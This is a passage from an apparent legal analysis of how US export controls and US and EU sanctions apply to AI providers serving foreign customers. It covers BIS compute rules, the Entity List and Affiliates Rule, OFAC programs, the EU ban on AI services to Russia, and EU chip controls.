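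However, the old opinions mainly covered the cloud provider's service. They did not establish that every shipment of chips to the provider was legal or free of conditions on remote use. In May 2025, BIS warned that exporters may need a license if they know a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train models for Chinese companies and the models are meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An operator that was merely a front for a Chinese buyer would also have faced legal trouble under the older rules.

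Wiley's reading is therefore stronger when an independent operator serves ordinary commercial customers. BIS has a better case if a Chinese company arranged the purchase and controlled the whole site, or if the supplier knew of a military use.

### Whether serving a hosted model counts

Section 744.24 poses little risk to a provider that runs its model only on chips in the United States, whoever its customers are. It could affect a provider that runs its model abroad, perhaps to give customers in Asia faster responses.

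An American company might run its model on 5,000 B200s in Tokyo and sell API access to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer, which uses the model to answer shoppers' questions. The subsidiary's ultimate parent is in a D:5 country, and the data center is far above 12,000,000 TPP. Does the American company provide significant compute to the retailer?

The answer is arguably yes. BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, supplied "to or for" a company, and it wants to prevent the use of that power for "training or running" advanced models. When the retailer's subsidiary sends a prompt, the chips in Tokyo run an advanced model for it.

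But a Chinese company that rents chips to run its own model also fits those words. Unlike an API customer, who can do only what the provider's service allows, the company chooses the software, can switch from running a model to training one, and keeps the results. BIS's summary focuses on data centers that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" and on stopping companies from using US chips to train advanced models, which an ordinary API customer does not do.

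Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's earlier position on remotely used software without overturning it. A hosted model is more like such software than like a rented chip, so ordinary API access probably does not count as compute under section 744.24. BIS does not appear to have confirmed this, and the words "indirect" and "for" could support the opposite view.

Even if API access did count, most customers would fall far below the threshold, provided that BIS counted only the computing power they use and not the whole data center's. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips, which have about the same TPP as H100s, generated some 14,800 tokens per second. At that rate, 758 chips would generate about 1.4 million tokens per second, or roughly 120 billion a day. Few companies buy that much. A provider's Chinese-owned customers might reach that level together, though, so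 the provider would need to know how much of its capacity they use, which is hard to measure when one chip processes several customers' requests at once.

Some services are closer to renting chips, such as reserving them for a single customer or letting a customer fine-tune a model on its own data. If a provider set aside 800 H100s in Tokyo for a Chinese-owned customer to train a private version of the provider's model, it could not safely call this ordinary API access. Even if the customer never got the weights, it would be using the chips for training, which is what BIS most wants to prevent.

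The rule may affect providers mainly through their contracts. Many rent their foreign servers, and the operators that own the chips have to worry about their tenants' customers using them indirectly. An operator in Tokyo can reasonably ask an American AI company to report its Chinese-owned customers, cap their use or exclude them. Because the operator needs its suppliers to keep shipping chips, the AI company may have to accept these terms even if its lawyers think that selling API access doesn't count as providing compute.

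## The Entity List and companies owned by listed parties

The Entity List names particular companies, institutes and people, whereas the rental rule treats every company headquartered in China the same way. The list also restricts much more than chips. It matters to an API provider when a listed company, or a company with listed shareholders, tries to open an account.

### How a company gets onto the list

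The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The grounds for listing are now much wider. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

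BIS can list a party that hasn't broken US export law or even handled US goods. It can even list a company that isn't at fault, if the company's government keeps preventing US officials from checking where goods went. BIS can't list US persons.

A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. It adds a party by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company listed. A listed company can apply in writing to be removed, but the restrictions continue until BIS publishes the removal.

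### What a listing requires

Each entry states which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. Many entries require a license for all items subject to the EAR, even EAR99 goods such as office chairs, and set a presumption of denial. Others cover only items on the Commerce Control List. License exceptions are almost never available.

The license requirement applies whenever a listed company is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. For example, even if a US-made scanner could otherwise go to a Dutch hospital without a license, the exporter needs one if a listed freight company carries it.

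Some entries also have a numbered footnote, which extends the license requirement to foreign-made goods that would otherwise be outside US law.

| Footnote | Main targets | Foreign-made goods that need a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Electronics, computing and telecom goods made with specified US technology |
| 3 | Russian and Belarusian military users and their suppliers | Goods made with US technology or software on the control list |
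| 4 | Chinese developers of advanced chips and supercomputers | Electronics, computing and telecom goods made with specified US technology |
| 5 | Companies in China's chip industry | Specified chipmaking equipment, depending on the supplier's country |

If a party's Entity List entry has no footnote, the ordinary tests decide whether foreign-made goods sold to it are subject to the EAR. A Japanese company could sell that party Japanese-made desks but not an H200, because the worldwide rule for advanced chips already covers the H200.

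### AI companies on the list

BIS added Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, and nine related companies to the Entity List on January 16, 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, states that the companies advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research." The entries require a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, and have no footnote. The notice does not give the facts behind the finding.

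Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis. It also said it already had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). That may be true of its software, but the listing also restricts its supply of American chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added another 16 companies the same day, 14 in China and two in Singapore. They included the chip designer Sophgo. Malay Mail (2025) reports that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo ended up illegally in a Huawei AI processor.

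On March 25, 2025, BIS listed 80 more parties in China, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and elsewhere, as it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Three groups matter for AI:

- **Inspur.** BIS listed six subsidiaries of this large Chinese cloud and server company for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military. Five are in China and one is in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.
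- **Suppliers of Sugon.** Nettrix, Suma Technology and two other companies had supported the development of very large supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* says they supplied Sugon, a supercomputer maker already on the list, with Intel and Nvidia hardware, among other things.
- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.** BIS listed this research institute together with Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. Tom's Hardware gives the ground as their involvement in developing AI models and advanced computing chips.

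*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved a much larger addition, which included DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. An addition takes effect only when BIS publishes it, so DeepSeek was not on the list as of the report's date, June 17, 2026. Trade diplomacy can therefore keep a company off the list even after the panel has approved listing it.

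Sellers also confuse the Entity List with the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The June 2026 version names Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026). The Pentagon's list mainly affects defense contracts, and being on it does not create a license requirement under the EAR.

### Whether a listed company can use a hosted model

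Suppose Zhipu opens an account with an American AI provider and sends prompts to a model in Oregon. Does the provider need a license?

Under BIS's published position, a customer's listing alone does not mean that a provider needs a license to sell it API access. BIS says in its FAQs that US companies may still deal with listed parties, because the list restricts only exports, reexports and transfers of items subject to the EAR. It also says that the EAR do not prohibit bank transfers unless they are connected to an unlawful transaction. Under the cloud computing opinions, a provider that keeps the software on its own server supplies no item, so the listing alone would not require a license for an account held by the Beijing Academy or an Inspur unit.

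This conclusion combines two BIS positions, neither written with language models in mind. It also depends on access to a hosted model not being an export, but the Commerce Department assumed in its June letter to Anthropic that foreigners' use of two models was an export. If that were true of hosted models generally, companies like Zhipu would need a license to use any American model, however weak.

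Even on the older view, a provider can easily supply an item along with the service. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) warned that common practices of cloud companies can unwittingly bring their services under export law. For a listed customer whose entry covers all items, the following would change the answer:

- **Software.** The provider needs a license to let the customer download a private desktop application or a connector for its internal network, though generally not for a public open-source library.
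- **Weights.** If the provider fine-tunes a model for the customer and sends it the unpublished weights, it exports an item.
- **Technical files and advice.** As BIS noted in 2009, unpublished manuals and instruction can be exports too.
- **Hardware.** A security key that the provider mails to the customer for logging in is a commodity.

BIS warns that releasing source code or technology to a listed company's foreign employee may need a license even inside the United States. At a listed university, the restrictions also cover professors and other employees. BIS does not regard students as part of the university, so the restrictions do not cover them, but enrollment there is a red flag that the seller has to look into.

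A provider may therefore prefer to refuse listed customers altogether. BIS treats a transaction "of any nature" with a listed party as a red flag, and a provider can be liable for supplying an item without a license regardless of what it knew. To serve Zhipu without risking a violation, a provider would have to block every private download, keep its support staff from sharing unpublished technical information, and check each new feature before release.

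The stated grounds for a listing create another risk, because the ban on knowingly supporting Chinese military-intelligence agencies also covers pure services. A provider that sells to a company listed for helping the Chinese military will find it harder to argue later that it had no reason to suspect such a use. These risks are good reasons for caution, but refusing a listed customer because of them is a business decision that the listing itself does not require.

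### The Affiliates Rule

BIS listed ten Zhipu companies by name because, under its traditional test, a listing covers a company and its branches but not a "legally distinct" company that it owns. For example, BIS listed Inspur Group in 2023 but, according to Sinocism, a newsletter about China, did not list its subsidiaries until March 2025.

BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions practice. It reasoned that listed companies could otherwise found new companies faster than officials could list them.

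The rule made sellers responsible for tracing ownership. A seller that knew a customer had a listed shareholder had to establish the size of the stake. If it could not, it needed a license or an available exception. Sellers were liable even if they did not know that a listed party held at least half the company. A significant minority stake was also a red flag. BIS admitted that ownership records are hard to obtain in some countries and that the government's combined screening list would no longer show every restricted company.

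BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce only 170 more license applications a year, even though the rule covers subsidiaries of listed companies worldwide. Sellers facing a presumption of denial would probably drop most of these customers rather than apply.

### The suspension, and its extension in November 2026

The rule applied for only six weeks. BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025. Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register, the rule would return a year later unless BIS extended the pause.

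The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on November 9, 2026. The notice uses both "through" and "until" for the end date, so a careful exporter should be ready for the controls to apply on January 10 itself.

BIS gave no reason for choosing two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also suspended its own controls on 16 American companies for two more months from November 10, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks. The Affiliates Rule's return therefore seems to depend at least partly on those talks.

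As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is not in force, and the traditional test applies. A separately incorporated subsidiary is not restricted merely because a listed company owns it. A seller still breaks the law if it knowingly supplies the listed company through a subsidiary that acts as a front. BIS also encourages extra checks on any affiliate.

The Affiliates Rule is suspended, but BIS's online copy of section 744.16 still includes a sentence from it, and only a note at the end shows that the sentence is suspended. BIS has also described foreign branches inconsistently. In the Affiliates Rule, it wrote that the old test did not normally cover a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia. But in its FAQs, which it updated on the day the suspension began, BIS treats branches as part of the listed company and applies the restrictions regardless of location. It is safer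 to treat the Malaysian office as listed.

### A company with two listed shareholders

Suppose a listed Chinese server maker owns 30 percent of a cloud company in Singapore, a listed Chinese chip designer owns 25 percent, and a Singaporean family owns the other 45 percent. Neither Chinese company has a majority, and the family is the largest shareholder.

The Affiliates Rule adds up the listed stakes:

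30% + 25% = 55%

That is above 50 percent, so the rule would restrict the Singapore company. If the two shareholders' entries differ, the stricter terms apply. For example, the chip designer's entry might cover all items with a presumption of denial, while the server maker's covers only control list items with case-by-case review. The chip designer's terms would then apply to the Singapore company, even though the server maker has the larger stake.

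Suppose the Singapore company owns half of a software firm in Vietnam, and a local founder owns the rest. The Vietnamese firm is also restricted, because the rule counts a restricted company's whole stake, here 50 percent. It does not multiply the stakes, which would give the listed companies an indirect share of only 27.5 percent (55% × 50%). If the chip designer cut its stake to 15 percent, the listed companies' combined stake in the Singapore company would fall to 45 percent and the rule would cover neither firm, though the minority stakes would still be a red flag.

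The headquarters test for advanced chips gives a different result because it depends on whether a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The Singapore company has its headquarters in Singapore, and no Chinese company controls it alone. The test does not appear to combine the stakes of unrelated shareholders. But if a single group in Beijing controlled both shareholders, it would indirectly hold 55 percent and would probably be the ultimate parent.

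| Customer | Affiliates Rule, if it returns | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company with 30% and 25% listed shareholders | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
| Vietnamese firm, half owned by that company | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
| Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Beijing retailer | Not restricted | Restricted |
| Singapore subsidiary of a listed Beijing company | Restricted | Restricted |

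The headquarters test restricts advanced computing items, but the Affiliates Rule can restrict everything subject to the EAR, including a private desktop application. Passing the headquarters test would not be enough to allow a chip sale, because Singapore has had its own license requirement since November 2026.

If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, BIS's older view would still allow an American provider to sell pure API access to the Singapore company, just as it would to the listed shareholders. But a provider that refuses listed customers as a matter of policy would have to decide whether to refuse their affiliates too. Checking names against the Entity List would not identify either the Singapore company or the Vietnamese firm, because neither is on it.

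## Sanctions that forbid serving a customer

A company on the Entity List can probably still buy API access. Sanctions prohibit such sales because they cover services as well as goods. The EU has explicitly banned giving companies in Russia access to hosted AI models.

### Blocked customers and the 50 percent rule

US persons may not deal with a company that OFAC has blocked. Dealing includes opening an account, taking a payment and answering a prompt. US persons are US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized in the United States, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country.

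OFAC treats a company as blocked, even if it hasn't named the company, when blocked parties together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. This rule is in force, unlike BIS's Affiliates Rule, which uses the same test.

The test can cover customers inside the United States. OFAC's *General License No. 128D* (2026) applies it to the subsidiaries of Lukoil International, the foreign holding company of a Russian oil group, and names Lukoil North America among them. A California provider that sells Lukoil North America a chatbot for its filling stations sends nothing abroad, so export controls would not apply, but the blocking sanctions do.

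A general license is OFAC's counterpart to a BIS license exception. Until April 24, 2027, this one permits transactions ordinarily incident and necessary to running Lukoil's filling stations outside Russia. It arguably covers a chatbot that answers drivers' complaints, but it does not cover one that helps the holding company plan its oil trading.

OFAC's test is based on ownership, not control. If a blocked businessman owns 49 percent of a company and picks all its directors, the company is not automatically blocked. A provider is still barred from dealing with the businessman himself, for example by letting him sign the contract.

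### Iran, Cuba, North Korea and occupied Ukraine

Some US programs cover whole territories, so the provider has to know where a customer is as well as who it is.

OFAC's Iran regulations forbid US persons to export services to Iran. They also forbid supplying services to someone in a third country if the US person knows, or has reason to know, that they are meant for Iran. The main exception for online companies is section 560.540, a general license for communications. According to OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), it covers free and paid services "incident to" the exchange of communications over the internet, software for those services, and cloud services that support them. An earlier version, OFAC's *General License D-2*, gives instant messaging, email and social networking as examples, and OFAC's *Publication of Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations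 Web General License D-2* (2022) adds translation and web maps.

OFAC wrote these examples before chatbots became common. Translating an Iranian student's emails or filtering spam for a messaging app is close to the text of the license. Writing pump control software for a factory in Isfahan is further from it, because the factory isn't using the model to communicate with anyone. General-purpose chat falls between these cases, because the user exchanges messages with a machine and the license appears to be meant for communication between people. The license is therefore a better basis for a translation product than for open API access, where the customer decides what the model does. It also generally excludes paid services for the Iranian government.

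The license can help a cloud company whose non-Iranian customers serve people in Iran. Such a customer might be a Canadian firm that runs a censorship-avoidance app on American servers. According to OFAC (2024), the cloud company may rely on the license if it checks the information it gets in the ordinary course of business.

The United States sharply tightened its Iran sanctions in 2026. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists nine suspended permissions, including those for academic exchanges, conferences and personal remittances. Section 560.540 is not on the list. But a provider whose service falls outside that section is unlikely to get an individual license, because OFAC began in September to presume denial for most Iran applications, according to MLex's *US tightens Iran sanctions licensing policy, fine for violations*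 (2026).

In August the government also added technology to the sectors of Iran's economy that can trigger secondary sanctions, which target foreigners outside US jurisdiction. A French AI company that sells to an Iranian software firm from French servers might not violate any US prohibition, but OFAC could still block it for a significant transaction with that sector. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) says the change adds little to OFAC's legal powers and is better read as a signal of whom OFAC will pursue.

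OFAC has had a similar license for internet communications with Cuba, which it widened in May 2024 to include more cloud services. The Cuba program is still changing, and Mr. Sanctions' *October 15, 2026* (2026) records new OFAC guidance from October 2026. OFAC has no comparably broad license for online services to North Korea. Providers are also more likely to see a false address than a North Korean one, because North Korean IT workers commonly pose as freelancers from other countries.

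In Ukraine, the US embargo covers Crimea and the Russian-controlled areas of Donetsk and Luhansk. OFAC still singles out these areas. RegAlert's *Publication of Iran-Related Web General Licenses U and V* (2026) notes that two licenses published in June exclude people in North Korea, Cuba and certain regions of Ukraine. Blocking all of Ukraine would also cut off Kyiv, so a provider has to locate customers by region.

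### The US limits on cloud services for Russia

The United States has no general embargo on Russia. It blocks many Russian companies and bans certain services, two of which concern software. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* covers:

- IT consultancy and design services
- IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software

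These bans took effect on September 12, 2024, and apply to any person located in Russia, regardless of the customer's size or purpose. OFAC (2024) explains that cloud-based services include software as a service, meaning programs that customers use over the internet. Enterprise management software includes programs for customer relations, supply chains and business intelligence. RegAlert's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) lists exclusions for companies owned by US persons and for software that the Commerce Department has authorized.

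The cloud ban covers enterprise management software, which a language model is not by itself. The ban applies if an American provider builds a model into a sales database for a Russian retailer, but probably not if the retailer only uses the model to write product descriptions.

Programming is harder to classify, because IT design services include developing software for a client. A provider can argue that it supplies a tool and that the customer does the designing. That argument is good for a model that completes lines of code, but weaker for an agent that builds a finished application from a description, which a Russian customer would once have hired a software company to do. OFAC wrote the ban in June 2024, when few such agents existed, and does not appear to have addressed them.

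Lowenstein Sandler's *New Prohibitions on Providing SaaS Services to Russia* notes that the Commerce Department issued its own restrictions at the same time, and that these also cover Belarus.

### Liability without intent

OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, but criminal liability requires willfulness. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Since 2024, the government has had ten years to bring a sanctions case, compared with five for most export violations.

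The sums add up quickly for a company with many small customers. Suppose a provider sells a $20 monthly subscription to 500 people in Sevastopol for a year, and no license covers the service. It has taken 6,000 payments worth $120,000. If each payment is a violation:

- The legal maximum is 6,000 × $377,700, or about $2.27 billion.
- OFAC's guidelines set a base penalty of $1,000 for each payment this small if the case is not egregious and the provider did not report itself. That makes $6 million.
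- If the provider did report itself, the base is half the value of the payments, or $60,000.

OFAC then adjusts the base penalty for factors such as the company's size, cooperation and compliance program. Its settlements show that a company's failure to use location data it holds counts heavily against the company.

SAP, a German software company, agreed in April 2021 to pay OFAC $2,132,174 for 190 apparent violations involving Iran. Some involved software downloads, and others involved cloud subscriptions that SAP's American subsidiaries had sold to companies with users in Iran. Internal audits in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 had found that SAP did not check downloaders' internet addresses and so could not tell which country its software went to. SAP did not fix this until 2015. With related settlements, it paid US authorities more than $8 million. US sanctions applied even though SAP is German,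 because the software and services came from the United States.

BitPay, an American company that processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, paid $507,375 in February 2021 to settle 2,102 apparent violations of US sanctions. Buyers in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and other sanctioned places had used its service for transactions worth about $129,000. BitPay had checked its merchants properly but not the merchants' buyers, even though it received some buyers' addresses and, from late 2017, their IP addresses.

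An API provider's position is close to BitPay's. Its customer may be a respectable app developer in Dubai whose users are in Tehran. If the app passes on its users' locations with each request, the provider has information much like BitPay's, so checking only the developer is not enough.

OFAC also pursues individuals who sell their expertise to companies in sanctioned countries. In September 2026, one person agreed to pay $1.4 million for having provided management consulting and advice to a leading Iranian software company, according to MLex.

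### Whether AI outputs are informational materials

Legion LegalTech invoked the exemption for informational materials in its suit over Fable 5. The exemption is a stronger argument against OFAC, because most OFAC programs rest on the emergency powers law that contains it. It covers materials such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds.

OFAC interprets the exemption narrowly. Under its regulations, the material must already be fully created at the time of the transaction. The exemption does not cover business consulting or substantive changes made to the material for a sanctioned customer.

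On that reading, a publisher could sell an Iranian library a finished collection of AI-written essays, but it could not rely on the exemption to sell the library an API that writes new ones, because those essays don't exist until the user requests them. The case for exemption is stronger for an API that retrieves published articles word for word than for one that summarizes them. Business advice from a model looks like consulting, whatever form it takes.

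The narrow reading can be challenged because the words "fully created" appear in OFAC's regulations but not in the statute. In 2004, publishers and authors sued after OFAC treated the editing of Iranian manuscripts as a forbidden service. OFAC responded with a general license for publishing, so the court did not settle the question. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because the app carries videos and other informational materials. Their reasoning helps an AI provider less than it helps a service that transmits what people have already made, because the provider's model produces the material for the customer. A provider could raise the argument in court, but it is not a safe basis for opening accounts in Iran.

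### The EU ban on AI services for Russia

EU law leaves much less to interpretation. On October 23, 2025, the Council of the EU adopted its 19th package of sanctions against Russia. The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) presents the package as blocking Russian access to advanced digital capabilities. The package added AI services to Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the article that already banned providing accounting, legal advice and IT consultancy to Russian companies. The new point (g) defines the banned services as "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". Inference means running a trained model to get an output.

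The ban took effect on November 25, 2025. In earlier rounds, companies had usually had time to wind down existing contracts, but this time they had only the 33 days before the ban applied.

The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), guidance dated January 22, explains the definition. A provider gives access to a model when it hosts the model and lets a customer use it, "often through an Application Programming Interface". Chat, image generation, translation, transcription and code generation all count. A platform is the computing power and software that customers use to train, adapt or run their own models. Point (h) separately bans high-performance computing services, including the rental of AI chips. The guidance mentions no minimum, so the EU bans renting even one AI chip to a Moscow company, whereas BIS's rental rule for Chinese companies begins at 758 H100s.

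The ban plainly covers the Russian government and companies established in Russia, but its edges are less obvious:

- **Branches and subsidiaries.** A Russian company's branch in Berlin has no legal personality of its own, so the ban covers it. A German subsidiary is a separate company and may buy AI services, provided that they are not really for the benefit of the parent in Russia.
- **Individuals.** A private person in Russia may have an account. An employee who uses one for a Russian company's work may not be a private customer in any real sense, and the regulation forbids knowing circumvention.

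It will be hard to tell whether an AI service benefits a subsidiary or its parent. The Commission's guidance on legal services contrasts advice on a local car lease, which mainly helps the subsidiary, with advice on a new global corporate structure. By analogy, a German subsidiary could use a model to answer German customers' emails, but not to write code for the whole group's product.

### Exceptions and prior authorization

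Article 5n provides relief through exemptions, which apply automatically, and derogations, which a national authority must approve first. The exemptions cover matters such as legal defense and health emergencies but not AI services, so every AI provider that wants to serve a Russian company must apply for a derogation.

Authorities can permit AI services that are necessary for humanitarian purposes, for civil society groups that promote democracy or human rights in Russia, for EU embassies there, or for hardware and software critical to health and safety. They can also permit services used only by Russian companies that firms from the EU or partner countries own or control, and services that Russian nationals need to keep contributing to international open-source projects. Other grounds for permission concern energy, nuclear power and telecommunications.

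An authorization is valid only in the member state that issued it, so a group that serves the same Russian subsidiary from Ireland and from Poland needs one from each. Under this article, authorities must assess each case and may not approve whole categories of transactions the way OFAC does with general licenses. They can cover similar services for one customer with a single authorization.

The 19th package also requires prior authorization for any service to the Russian government that Article 5n does not ban outright, including water and electricity for Russian embassies. The rules are stricter for AI. An authority may allow IT consultancy that a Russian embassy in Vienna strictly needs to function, but the derogation for embassies does not mention AI services, so the embassy cannot use it to get a chatbot account.

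### Belarus and the later packages

The October 2025 package extended certain service restrictions to the EU's separate sanctions on Belarus, where Regulation 765/2006 has a parallel ban on AI services. A provider that has closed its Russian business accounts therefore has to treat Belarusian businesses much the same way, but check that regulation for the exceptions.

The Council has adopted three more packages since then, without loosening the AI clause. The 20th, in April 2026, also banned managing a customer's computer security, a service that AI companies increasingly sell. Steptoe's *EU Council adopts 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026) gives May 25 as the ban's starting date. The 21st, in July, extended several derogations for companies leaving Russia to the end of 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU Council adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026).

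The 22nd package added about 1,600 people and companies to the EU's asset freeze list on October 12, 2026. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) reports that more than half of them have ties to ballistic missile production. For listed companies in Russia, the freeze adds little to the AI ban. It matters more for listed companies elsewhere, such as the firms in China and the United Arab Emirates that earlier packages named, because Article 5n does not cover them. An asset freeze forbids making funds or "economic resources" available to a listed party. API credits that a company could resell probably count as economic resources. A single answer from the API less clearly counts, so the EU's freeze is less clearly a ban on services than OFAC's blocking sanctions are.

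The US was easing some of its sanctions that week. The Treasury had just licensed sales of Russian diesel until April 7, 2027, and EU foreign ministers criticized the decision at the meeting where they approved the package, according to Kommersant's *Евросоюз в пику Дональду Трампу одобрил новый 22-й пакет антироссийских санкций* (2026). The diesel license did not change the limits on cloud services, but an AI company cannot assume that US and EU sanctions will change together.

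### Who has to obey the EU ban

Article 13 of *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (Council of the European Union, 2014) applies the ban to companies incorporated in a member state, EU nationals anywhere in the world, and everyone inside the EU. It also applies the ban to any other company for business it does wholly or partly in the EU.

An American AI company's Irish subsidiary must fully comply with EU sanctions because it is an Irish company. Its parent in San Francisco does not have to comply if it sells from the United States. But if the parent runs the model on servers in Frankfurt for a Russian customer, it may have to comply, because it may be doing part of that business in the EU. A French engineer at the San Francisco office is bound as an individual and may not help serve the customer.

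The Irish subsidiary cannot get around the sanctions by passing the customer to a company it owns in Dubai. The European Commission says that supplying a Russian company through a subsidiary in a third country could count as providing the service indirectly, which is forbidden. EU companies must also use their best efforts to keep the foreign companies they control from undermining the sanctions. Neither rule extends from the Irish subsidiary to its American parent.

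US sanctions can bind the same Irish company, because the Cuba and Iran programs cover foreign companies that US persons own or control. The Cuba program conflicts directly with an EU law, the Blocking Statute, which forbids EU companies to comply with the US embargo unless the Commission allows it. The Irish subsidiary may therefore have to show commercial grounds for refusing a Cuban customer.

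### One Moscow software firm under both systems

Suppose a software firm in Moscow wants API access to a model that writes code. The firm has 40 employees and two Russian owners, neither of whom is on any sanctions list.

An American provider selling from the United States first checks OFAC's list and finds neither the firm nor its owners on it. Russia is not under a general embargo, so the provider then has to ask what the firm will do with the model. The ban on IT design services is a serious obstacle if the firm wants an agent to build whole applications, but the sale is probably lawful if it wants help with documentation. The firm must also find a way to pay, and OFAC has blocked many of Russia's large banks.

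The provider's Irish subsidiary cannot serve this customer, whatever the intended use, because the customer is a company established in Russia, the service is access to a model, and no derogation applies.

Small changes in the customer alter the result:

| Customer | US company selling from the US | Its Irish subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| The Moscow firm | Depends on the use | Prohibited |
| Its founder, for private use | Depends on the use | Allowed |
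| Its Armenian subsidiary, for local work | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |
| Its Armenian subsidiary, for the Moscow product | Depends on the use | Prohibited |
| The same firm, if a German company owned it | Depends on the use | Needs authorization |
| The same firm, if a bank that both sides sanction owned half | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The founder's case comes out differently because OFAC's ban on IT services covers individuals in Russia, while the EU's ban on AI services does not.

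The two systems also treat mistakes differently. Suppose the firm opens an account under the name of an invented Armenian company and uses it to build applications. OFAC can penalize the American provider even if the deception was convincing, although it would consider the provider's checks when setting the amount. Under EU law, the Irish subsidiary has a defense if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was serving a Russian company. The subsidiary would struggle to use that defense if every login came from Moscow.

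## How the EU Dual-Use Regulation treats AI

The EU's general export control law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), is known as the Dual-Use Regulation and applies to exports to every country outside the EU. It does not mention AI services, although the EU's sanctions on Russia ban them by name. Powerful AI chips need an authorization (the EU's term for a license), but model weights generally do not, and the regulation covers API access only in unusual cases.

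The regulation's control list, Annex I, resembles the American one because both draw on the same international agreements, and its codes work the same way. But a listing has broader consequences in the EU. The United States lets most countries receive an H100 without a license, whereas exporters always need an authorization to send a listed item out of the EU, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the German software company AEB.

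The authorization requirement is mostly a formality for exports to close partners. A standing permission called EU001 covers most listed items bound for the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Iceland. A Dutch reseller can use it to send H100s to London, but has to apply for an authorization to send them to Singapore. The chips move freely between EU countries, and the seller only has to state in the sales documents that they are subject to controls if they leave the EU.

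### Chips and the threshold of 6,000

The H100 has been on the EU list since November 15, 2025, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced Annex I. The new entry 3A501.a.16 covers any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more, calculated with the same formula as in the US rules.

| Chip | TPP | US list | EU list of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | About 36,000 | 3A090.a | Listed |
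| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 3A090.a | Listed |
| RTX 4090 | About 5,300 | 3A090.a | Not listed |
| A quarter of an H100, sold as a separate chip | 3,958 | 3A090.a | Not listed |
| H20 | 2,368 | Neither .a nor .b | Not listed |

The EU entry, 3A501, does not use performance density, so a designer could avoid the control by splitting the H100 into four separately packaged chips, as the fourth row shows. The entry also has no counterpart to the US control on separate high-bandwidth memory.

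The entry makes no exception for gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so it is listed. Another entry, 4A507, covers computers and circuit boards that contain a listed chip. The regulation also counts travelers who carry listed items in their baggage as exporters. On a literal reading, a student who flies from Munich to Istanbul with a desktop computer containing this card therefore needs an authorization.

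The official explanation of the threshold contains an arithmetic mistake. It gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second as an example of a speed that reaches 6,000, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, the US threshold. The correct figure is 375 trillion. The threshold in the entry should take precedence over the explanation, though the maker of a chip whose speed falls between the two figures would be wise to ask its national authority.

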